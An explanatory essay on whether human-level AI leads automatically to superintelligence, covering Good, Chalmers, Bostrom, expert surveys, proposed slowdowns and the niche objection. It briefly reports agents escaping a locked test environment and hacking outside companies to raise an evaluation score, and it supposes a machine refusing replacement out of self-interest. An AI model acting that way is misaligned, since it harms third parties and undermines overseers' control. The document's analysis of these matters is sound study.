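# Does human-level AI automatically lead to superintelligence? The argument and the anthropocentric-bias objection

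## What the question asks

Human-level AI would match an ordinary person across all kinds of mental work, while superintelligence would far outperform the best people. Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence assume that human-level machines will lead to superintelligent ones soon and more or less automatically. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this claim in 1965. Critics reply that nobody has shown it to be true. Some of them think it rests on an anthropocentric view of human intelligence as a peak or a special threshold, when it may only be a set of abilities that suit one species' way of life. Others argue from nearly the opposite premise, that human thought is already universal, so no machine could have ideas that people could not in principle understand.

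The answer affects how much danger AI poses and how long people have to prepare for it. People already cope with human-level agents that mean harm, namely other people, by outnumbering them, auditing their accounts and changing the locks. The arguments that AI could cause human extinction concern a system that can out-plan everyone who tries to correct it, and most of them rely on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to explain how such a system would come to exist. If the step happens quickly, the builders of the first human-level system have little time to find out whether its goals are safe. If it takes fifty years, governments and laboratories can run tests and change course. If it never happens, those arguments lose a premise, though a million copies of a human-level system working toward the same harmful end would still be dangerous. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher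 David Chalmers (2010) lists both the end of the human race and a cure for all known diseases among the possible results of superintelligence, and thinks even a small chance of either is reason to plan ahead.

### Three kinds of machine

Human-level AI is AI at least as capable as an ordinary human across the range of human cognitive tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree about what AGI requires. For example, a small firm could use such a program as a remote office worker. It would learn the filing system in its first week, chase late invoices, plan the manager's travel, and pick up a new card game when someone explained the rules. It would only have to do these things, and almost anything else that came up, about as well as the person who would otherwise have the job.

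Human-complete AI is a term from the AI writer Carlos Perez, who thinks human cognition fits a niche. It means AI with the same capabilities as a human, including a grasp of human intentions and social context. Suppose the manager ends a long argument by writing "Fine, do it your way." A human colleague would know that she has not agreed and that somebody should go and talk to her, and so would a human-complete system. A system that took the message as permission would not be human-complete, though it could still do the invoices perfectly.

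Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition of the term, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in "virtually all domains of interest". A program that nobody can beat at chess does not qualify. A system that found proofs no mathematician could find would qualify only if it also negotiated better than the best diplomats, designed better chips than the best engineers, and outperformed the best humans at nearly everything else people use their minds for.

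Chalmers sets a higher bar, defining superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also holds that making a system faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. An exact copy of a human mind running a million times faster than the original would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour. Bostrom calls this "speed superintelligence", but by Chalmers's rule the copy is exactly as intelligent as the original. So a writer who denies that any machine could have thoughts beyond human reach can still accept superintelligence in one of Bostrom's senses.

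### Four meanings of "automatically"

Someone who says that human-level AI leads automatically to superintelligence may be making any of four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Human-level AI is a necessary stage on the way to it.
3. Human-level AI is sufficient: once it exists, superintelligence follows unless something gets in the way.
4. Superintelligence follows quickly.

The possibility of superintelligence is the easiest of these to grant. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the limits of physics, and few critics base their argument on denying that. But possibility alone tells us little about whether superintelligence will be built. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic may also be possible, yet it may never be built.

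Human-level AI is necessary for superintelligence in a trivial sense, because anything superintelligent is also at least human-level. The more interesting claim is that engineers must first build a system with roughly human ability in every area, and there is no obvious reason why they must. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, but nobody first built a machine that could do everything a bird can. Similarly, a system that was superb at AI research but very bad at understanding social situations might bring about superintelligence without being human-level itself.

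Arguments about risk depend mostly on whether human-level AI is sufficient for superintelligence and how quickly superintelligence would follow, and these two questions are easy to confuse. Chalmers divides the step into two parts, first to AI more intelligent than the smartest human and then to AI far more intelligent, and he qualifies both with "absent defeaters" and "soon after". A defeater is something that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. He does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, since that would make the claim nearly empty. He stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. He finds "within years" not unreasonable, but someone could accept everything he says here and still expect the change to take about twenty years.

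An engineer might believe, for instance, that human-level machines would eventually reach superintelligence because research accumulates, but that each advance would have to wait for new chip factories. She accepts the sufficiency claim but rejects the speed claim. Her colleague expects a narrow research machine with no common sense to reach superintelligence before any human-level machine does, so he rejects the necessity claim but may accept the other three. Their boss thinks human-level machines would stall because they would have nothing better than human examples to learn from. The boss may accept only the claim that superintelligence is possible.

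### What g measures

Talk of machines becoming "more intelligent" suggests that intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists have something that looks like one. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, including subjects with little obvious in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in adults across tests of vocabulary, mental rotation, memory for digits and much else. The general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that captures these correlations, nearly all of which are positive.

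In its simplest form the model is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and $g_i$ is that person's standing on the common factor, rescaled the same way. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how closely test $j$ tracks the factor. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is everything else that affects the score, and is assumed to be unrelated to $g$ and unrelated across tests. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and mental rotation 0.7, their predicted correlation is 0.56.

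That calculation measures only how people differ from one another. The rescaling subtracts the average, so it removes whatever everyone has equally. Nearly every child learns a first language without lessons. This ability distinguishes humans from chimpanzees as much as anything does, but insofar as everyone has it, it adds nothing to g. If everyone's score on every test doubled, each person's g would stay the same. Testing a thousand people of identical ability would produce only noise, with no g to find, however clever they were.

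So the existence of g does not establish a scale that runs from mouse to human to superintelligence. It may still be a hint of some underlying general ability, and whether a similar factor turns up among machines is a separate empirical question. Chalmers's argument needs a measure of intelligence that can compare systems of any kind, and he openly assumes one at the start.

### Two opposite charges of bias

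In this debate, anthropocentric bias means treating human abilities as the standard, peak or natural threshold of intelligence without independent reason. Each side accuses the other of this bias, but for opposite reasons.

People who expect human-level AI to lead to superintelligence are accused of treating human level as a special threshold. Nobody predicts an explosion when a machine matches a crow, so critics ask why anything in particular should happen when one matches a human. People who doubt the step are accused of treating human level as a ceiling, as though progress that carried machines past mice and monkeys must stop at *Homo sapiens*. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, who was promoting AGI research when most of the field thought it cranky: "The human level is an arbitrary point." Goertzel's circle took this as grounds for expecting machines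 to go past it. The same claim supports their opponents equally well, because if the point is arbitrary, there is no obvious reason for progress to either stop or take off there.

Both sides may have an independent reason for treating the human level as special. Humans now design AI, so a machine that matched them could do that job. This is the core of Good's argument, and it would apply equally to any other species that designed AI. Doubters can point out that today's models learn largely from what people have written, which might keep them near the writers' level. Either reason could be bad, but calling a view anthropocentric is not enough to refute it.

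### Whether human-level AI already exists

If human-level AI is already here, people can watch for the step to superintelligence instead of only forecasting it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that machines had already achieved generality, which they considered the property that mattered. Musser explains this idea by separating generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

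In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Hassabis said current systems still lacked several things, including the ability to learn from a few examples, the ability to learn continuously and a better long-term memory. He put AGI five to ten years away.

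Early in February, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two of them philosophers, concluded that AGI has arrived. They use a looser definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as denying that any "bright line" test exists. They judge machines as they would judge a stranger, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The four say that frontier models meet the first two tiers and that almost no human meets the third.

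Much of this disagreement is about where to set the bar for human-level AI. A model that has won an olympiad gold medal but has not produced a scientific revolution can meet Chen and colleagues' standard and fail Hassabis's, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the model. But some of the disagreement is substantive. Ordinary people learn from a few examples and keep learning all their lives, so those gaps on Hassabis's list count against the machines even by the lower standard. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That seems right about a skill once it is acquired, but it doesn't address a system that cannot retain what it learned last week, a problem that would soon make an office worker unable to keep their job.

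Philosophers found other weak points. Daniel Story noted in a comment at Daily Nous that the four define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for bringing up the body, which humans use in many cognitive tasks. Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticises them for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all, since a large enough look-up table could give every right answer and nobody would call it intelligent. His objection matters less for the step to superintelligence, because Chalmers deliberately measures intelligence by behaviour, on the grounds that a system that produces superintelligent results will transform the world whether or not it understands them.

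In September, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that month that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). A system might meet that standard while failing at many tasks that nobody pays for.

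The strongest evidence that Astra is AGI came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player must work out the goal as well as the moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 percent with the standard setup. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found it. AGI Society notes that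 the combined achievements of several systems don't prove that any one of them could do it all.

Hassabis still places AGI in the future but now expects it sooner. In May he told Axios that it could come in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). By October he was saying two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. Kanchwala also describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", which trains a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and checks whether it arrives at general relativity by itself. LEAP, an expert panel, chose another demanding standard, which requires AI to outperform top-decile experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median date was 2050.

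The choice of definition also changes how fast the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will seem. By Chen and colleagues' definition, AI had already reached human level by February 2026, so each further year without superintelligence would be some evidence against a quick step. A machine that passed the Einstein Test would already outdo nearly everyone alive at physics, and perhaps at much else. If superintelligence followed six months later, the step would seem quick partly because the test sets a late starting point.

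## The case that superintelligence follows human-level AI

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected such a machine by 2000 and claimed that human survival depends on building one early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

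Good starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone. A human-level machine only matches an ordinary person, who cannot design an AI system. Good explains how a very clever machine might lead to far cleverer ones, but not how to get from a human-level machine to the very clever one.

Chalmers fills that gap with an argument in three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence in his demanding sense. The premises are:

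1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three carry the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers calls them the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise.

The equivalence premise matters least here, because the dispute is about what happens once human-level AI exists. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to manage it faster. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

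### Extendible methods

Software usually improves after its first working version, and Chalmers expects the same of human-level AI. His argument relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if people produce human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. Most of this follows from the definition, but Chalmers still has to show that the first method to reach human level will be extendible.

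Machine learning looks like a good candidate. Engineers choose a network and a training procedure, and the program adjusts itself to fit its data or to earn rewards. They can get a better system by improving the learning algorithm or by training for longer with more data and computing power, without understanding how the finished system thinks. Chalmers says much the same of writing a program by hand and of artificial evolution, in which engineers vary a population of programs and keep the best.

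Chalmers points out that some methods of making human-level intelligence do not obviously extend to making greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, since parents can't get cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain neuron by neuron, has a similar problem. A more detailed scan gives a more faithful copy, but even a perfect copy would only be as intelligent as the original person. Chalmers still thinks emulation could help indirectly, since people could run emulated researchers on fast hardware and have them look for a method that does extend.

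Chalmers considers three ways to reject the extension premise. Humans might already be as intelligent as anything can be, they might be at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, or their ability to create intelligence might run out just as it reaches the human level. He finds none of these very plausible, partly because it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived near an upper limit.

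But a method can also be extendible for years and then reach a limit. Engineers can improve a photocopier until its copies are indistinguishable from the originals, and after that, better copying can't produce a better page. Training a system to imitate people might reach a similar limit. This worry is harder to dismiss than the ones on Chalmers's list because it explains why progress would stall at the human level in particular. How far it applies depends on how much of a system's training is imitation, so it concerns particular methods rather than intelligence in general.

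### The induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the amplification premise by writing out Good's argument as a mathematical induction. It starts with human designers, AI₀, who build a machine, AI₁, that is slightly more intelligent than anyone alive. AI₁ should therefore be a better designer than they are. Since AI₁ was the best machine they could build, it should be able to build a better one, AI₂. The same reasoning applied to AI₂ gives AI₃, and after enough steps the gap between the latest machine and the most intelligent human is as large as the gap between that human and a mouse.

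The weak point is the claim that each machine's advantage over its maker carries over in full to the next machine. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and states it as the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, each machine might be more intelligent than the one before but by less and less, so the chain can go on indefinitely without intelligence rising much.

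Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Chalmers imagines a machine, a little above human level, that needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor also needs two years of working time, but because it runs twice as fast these take one calendar year. The next generation takes six months. If $I_n$ is the intelligence of the $n$th successor as a multiple of the first machine's, and $T_n$ is the number of calendar years that have passed when it appears, then

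$$I_n = 1.1^n, \qquad T_n = 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{2}{2^{\,n-1}} = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

However many generations there are, they all fit within four years. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers offers as an example, the 49th successor is the first to reach it. On these assumptions, that successor would take less than a millionth of a second to design. This is absurd, and Chalmers agrees that physical limits would take effect long before then. But if hardware stops getting faster after ten generations, at about a thousand times the original speed, each later generation takes about 17 hours, and the 49th still arrives less than a month after the four-year mark.

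If each generation is more intelligent but no faster than the last, forty-nine generations at two years each take 98 years. Most of the suddenness in the example therefore comes from faster hardware, and hardware has this effect only if a new generation requires nothing but thinking. Planners who think a thousand times faster would not get a chip factory built a thousand times sooner.

If instead the speed-ups remain but the proportionality thesis fails, the final machine would be extremely fast but only modestly more intelligent than the first. Chalmers describes a case of diminishing returns in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded over infinitely many generations, these gains would total only about 21 percent.

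Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only for a hundred or so generations. He also thinks that gains might grow instead of shrinking, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person in his place would have invented nothing important. This comparison suggests that the products of design can improve steeply with the designer's ability, but Turing's gift was for designing computers, and the thesis is about intelligent systems that produce systems more intelligent than themselves.

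The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 10 percent per generation becomes a fixed increase per generation, which sounds much less like an explosion. Chalmers accepts that his argument will succeed on some measures of intelligence and fail on others. He requires only a measure on which a high enough score matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent than any human". He also restates the argument for narrower abilities, such as programming, that could improve themselves without general intelligence. Since 2010 researchers have begun to measure the returns to AI research directly, which tests the thesis better than reasoning about Turing does.

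### What a digital mind could do without becoming cleverer

The induction, if it works, produces machines that think better than humans do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the kind that Good and Chalmers describe quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The book describes two other ways for a system to greatly outperform people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.

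Speed and collective superintelligence could come from ordinary advantages that software has over brains, without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of his day ran at about two billion cycles a second. A program can be copied in minutes, skills included, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Engineers can expand a program's memory by adding hardware. Programmers can also edit one copy of a program and discard it if the change makes it worse, which they cannot do with a person.

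Suppose a drug regulator has a system that reviews reports of side effects exactly as well as an ordinary pharmacist. It works 20 times as fast as a person, and the regulator runs 500 copies. In one year the copies do 10,000 pharmacist-years of work, and they can pool what they find in every report in the country. They might well spot a reaction too rare for any single pharmacist to notice. But their judgement is still that of an ordinary pharmacist, so if ordinary pharmacists tend to overlook a certain kind of evidence, all 500 copies will probably overlook it too.

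In Bostrom's terms, the speed-up is a step towards speed superintelligence and the copying a step towards collective superintelligence, though the regulator's system is much too narrow to qualify as either. Extra memory could help with both. Editing leads most directly to quality superintelligence, because it lets engineers search for better minds by trial and error. Bostrom argues that the distinction matters less in the long run, since any of the three kinds could eventually build the other two. For example, a system that did centuries of research in a month would have a lot of time to work out how to build a smarter one.

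Since Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, speeding up a human-level system would not make it AI+, let alone AI++. An argument that relies on digital speed to get to superintelligence therefore supports a different conclusion from his, though the difference might not matter to anyone competing with such a system.

The argument from addition is simpler still. Existing software already beats people at arithmetic, chess, searching large databases and much else. Good believed that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people in imagination. A human-complete AI would have the human strengths too, including the ability to understand what people want. Once connected to existing software, it could do everything a person does and everything the software does, so it would surpass any unaided human without further research. The office worker from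 earlier would understand that the manager's "Fine, do it your way" was not a yes, and would also play chess better than the world champion and remember every invoice the firm had ever sent.

But people can use software too. An accountant with a spreadsheet already combines human judgement with machine arithmetic, and nobody calls her superintelligent. Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the human baseline at current human standards and counting a technologically extended mind as artificial, but that definition doesn't answer the practical question. The AI would have a faster connection to its software. The accountant reads the screen and types a few words a second, while the AI could call a thousand programs in the time she takes to open one. That would make it a very good accountant, plausibly better than any alive, but it would not greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every domain.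 Where no good software exists, the combined system is only as good as its human-level part. Adding software to human-level AI therefore produces, by itself, a system somewhat better than people. Reaching any of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence also requires speed, copying or self-improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine several of these arguments in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it, and superintelligence as doing both far better than any human at almost everything. Much of their case concerns hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand transistor operations to match one firing, a machine could still think about ten thousand times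 as fast as a person, doing a year of thinking in under an hour. That figure compares single components, but a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, so the machine would also need enough transistors to match them all.

The book then adds copying, larger memories and AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the human level itself. They say nobody knows how capable an AI must be to start a chain of AIs building AIs that ends in superintelligence, and that the threshold might be above or below the human level. Chalmers had also noted that self-improvement could in principle begin in a system far less intelligent than a person. If self-improvement need not start at the human level, the objection that the argument treats human ability as a magic threshold is somewhat weaker, at least against these versions.

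### How soon researchers expect it

In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books. His paper helped change that, and he later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions on it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026).

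AI researchers have answered survey questions about this step. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked how likely it was that, once human-level machine intelligence existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most recent large survey with a similar question, which was about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The paper appeared in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The table gives the median answers.

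| Survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, attendees of AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher thus thinks that superintelligence will probably follow within a generation, but probably not within two years, let alone overnight. Chalmers claims something similar, since by "soon after" he means within decades, though he adds "absent defeaters", whereas the survey respondents may have been allowing for wars and bans. Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five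 years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

These numbers deserve less weight than the size of the survey suggests. Although 2,778 people took part in 2023, each saw only some of the questions, and 282 answered the one about vastly better AI, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. The survey also set the starting point above an ordinary person's level, because it defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That higher starting point should make the remaining step look shorter, but the median respondent still gave a 40 percent chance that it would take more than thirty years.

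The 2023 survey also suggests that people answer such questions without a settled view. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo humans at all tasks by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance of machines being able to take over all occupations until 2116, though the two ought to be nearly the same thing. If rewording a question can move the answer by about seventy years, nobody should put much weight on the difference between 50 percent and 60 percent.

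Forecasts since then have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, the panel whose median date for a demanding form of AGI was 2050. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of the problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and professional-grade forecasters had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

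These misses don't show that the step to superintelligence will be quick, because an expert can be wrong about when machines will reach one milestone and right about how long the next will take. But they do count against treating the 10 percent figure as an upper limit. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports more detailed interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether recursive improvement is possible and how soon it might come.

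### What could prevent it

Chalmers groups the ways his argument could fail into three kinds. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, would mean that no ability can amplify itself in the way Good imagined. Correlation obstacles would mean that one ability does grow explosively but few others improve with it. Machines might become extremely good at programming, for example, but remain poor at diplomacy. Defeaters, which he suspects are the most serious, would leave the capacity intact but unused.

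Some defeaters depend on circumstances. A world war could wreck the factories, or AI development could run short of energy or money, as most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of something. Chalmers expects energy to last for many generations of AI+. He thinks motives are the more likely obstacle. People might lose interest in building such systems, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline, either because their designers made them reluctant or because a machine clever enough to design its successor might also see that being replaced is not in its interest. Someone could object that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI would be enough. Chalmers grants that this could be right if such a machine came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might already be able to stop it.

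In 2010 these cases were hypothetical, but by late 2026 forecasters were writing the condition into their predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", in 2027 some company will have AI systems so good at research that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using those systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

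The best-known attempt to make a slowdown possible is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). About 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI. They say their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

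The signatories want governments involved because no company wants to slow down alone. Chalmers encountered the same problem when discussing the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not block AI+, because blocking it would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a security incident changed attitudes in July. OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on an evaluation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breach had forced it to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare.

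In the autumn, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This is the process Good described, although people are still involved in it so far. By "pacing" Amodei means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check, and he does not want training to stop. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

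One such limit is a waiting period during which nobody may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In Chalmers's numerical example, where hardware stops getting faster after ten generations, the rule would impose 48 waits. At 90 days each, they would add almost twelve years, so superintelligence would arrive after about sixteen years instead of four. The shortest generations would take at least three months instead of 17 hours. A 90-day wait adds little to a two-year development cycle, but it would become the main limit on progress if the cycle shrank to days.

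Sixteen years is still "soon after" by Chalmers's standard, so a waiting period would not defeat his argument as a permanent ban would. It would only delay superintelligence, and only for as long as every developer with a capable enough model kept to it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would add less than two years in the same example. The Straits Times takes the short wait as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and it has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

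## The objection that human cognition is fitted to a niche

Good's followers expect human-level AI to lead to superintelligence by itself, through a process that bans and waiting periods would interrupt. Other critics doubt that matching people would start this process. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual story about AI as three eras: a long one when machines are narrow and inferior to people, a short one when they match people, and a mysterious one when they exceed them. These critics object to the middle era because they see no reason why a machine with one species' particular set of abilities should be close to superintelligence.

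Carlos Perez made this case in January 2021. In numbered steps, his argument is:

1. "General" in "artificial general intelligence" is a human measure. People call a machine general when it can do the range of things that humans do.
2. Human cognition took its shape from the human niche, the conditions and way of life to which the species adapted.
3. Hard problems may need skills other than the ones this niche produced.
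4. An AI that understands humans must share human biases.
5. So human-complete AI would be a module through which a superintelligence relates to people, and not its core.

Human abilities include skills like those of embassy staff, who have to understand the local language and sense of humour but aren't expected to design power stations back home. Perez accepts that superintelligence is possible, but he denies that building a machine with human abilities would bring anyone much closer to it. If he is right, human-level AI is neither sufficient for superintelligence nor a necessary stage on the way.

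### "General" as a human measure

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not actually good at chess. The best computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. He only looks good next to other people, who are bad at chess. The paper, co-written by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that the same illusion affects the whole idea of general intelligence, because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also rejects the idea, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

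In *Copernican revolutions of the mind*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2021) argues that human intelligence falls short of being general, partly because no single person can do more than a tiny part of what humanity can do. Togelius cannot intubate a patient, repair a jet engine or dance a tango, and most such skills take years to learn. He thinks people overlook this because they live in a world that other people designed for them. A traveller can land at almost any airport and buy a coffee, which feels like intelligence but depends heavily on how the airport was designed. He also cites experiments in which people greatly overestimated how well they understood zippers and toilets, and could not explain how they work.

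All this supports Perez's first premise, but it barely weakens the case for superintelligence, because people who expect it mostly accept that premise. The reference page *general intelligence*, which takes their side, concedes that people are "not perfectly general". They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reports broad agreement that human intelligence has limited scope and that any real machine's will too.

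The Carlsen example even supports the other side. People have studied chess for centuries, yet machines surpassed the best players without stalling at their level. Togelius's examples of jet engines and tangos also suggest an advantage for machines, since what one person can learn is limited largely by lifespan, and a surgeon cannot transfer her training to a pilot. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, notes that software could, at least in theory, combine skills that no one person can have together.

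### Problems outside the niche

The more interesting shortfall Togelius describes is that some mental tasks are beyond every unaided human, though computers do many of them daily. Examples are searching large databases, splitting big numbers into prime factors and finding the shortest path through a large network. People are very bad at these tasks, and cannot do them at all for most problem sizes.

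Togelius rejects the reply that a person could do anything a computer can by working through the program one instruction at a time. He argues that human memory can't reliably hold millions of arbitrary symbols, and that someone who wrote them all down would no longer be an unaided human but part of a system that includes the written records. That system would also be very slow. Togelius says that a person trying to mine Bitcoin by hand would die before finishing the computation. At one step per second, without sleep, a person would need about 63 years to get through what a processor running at two billion cycles a second does in one second.

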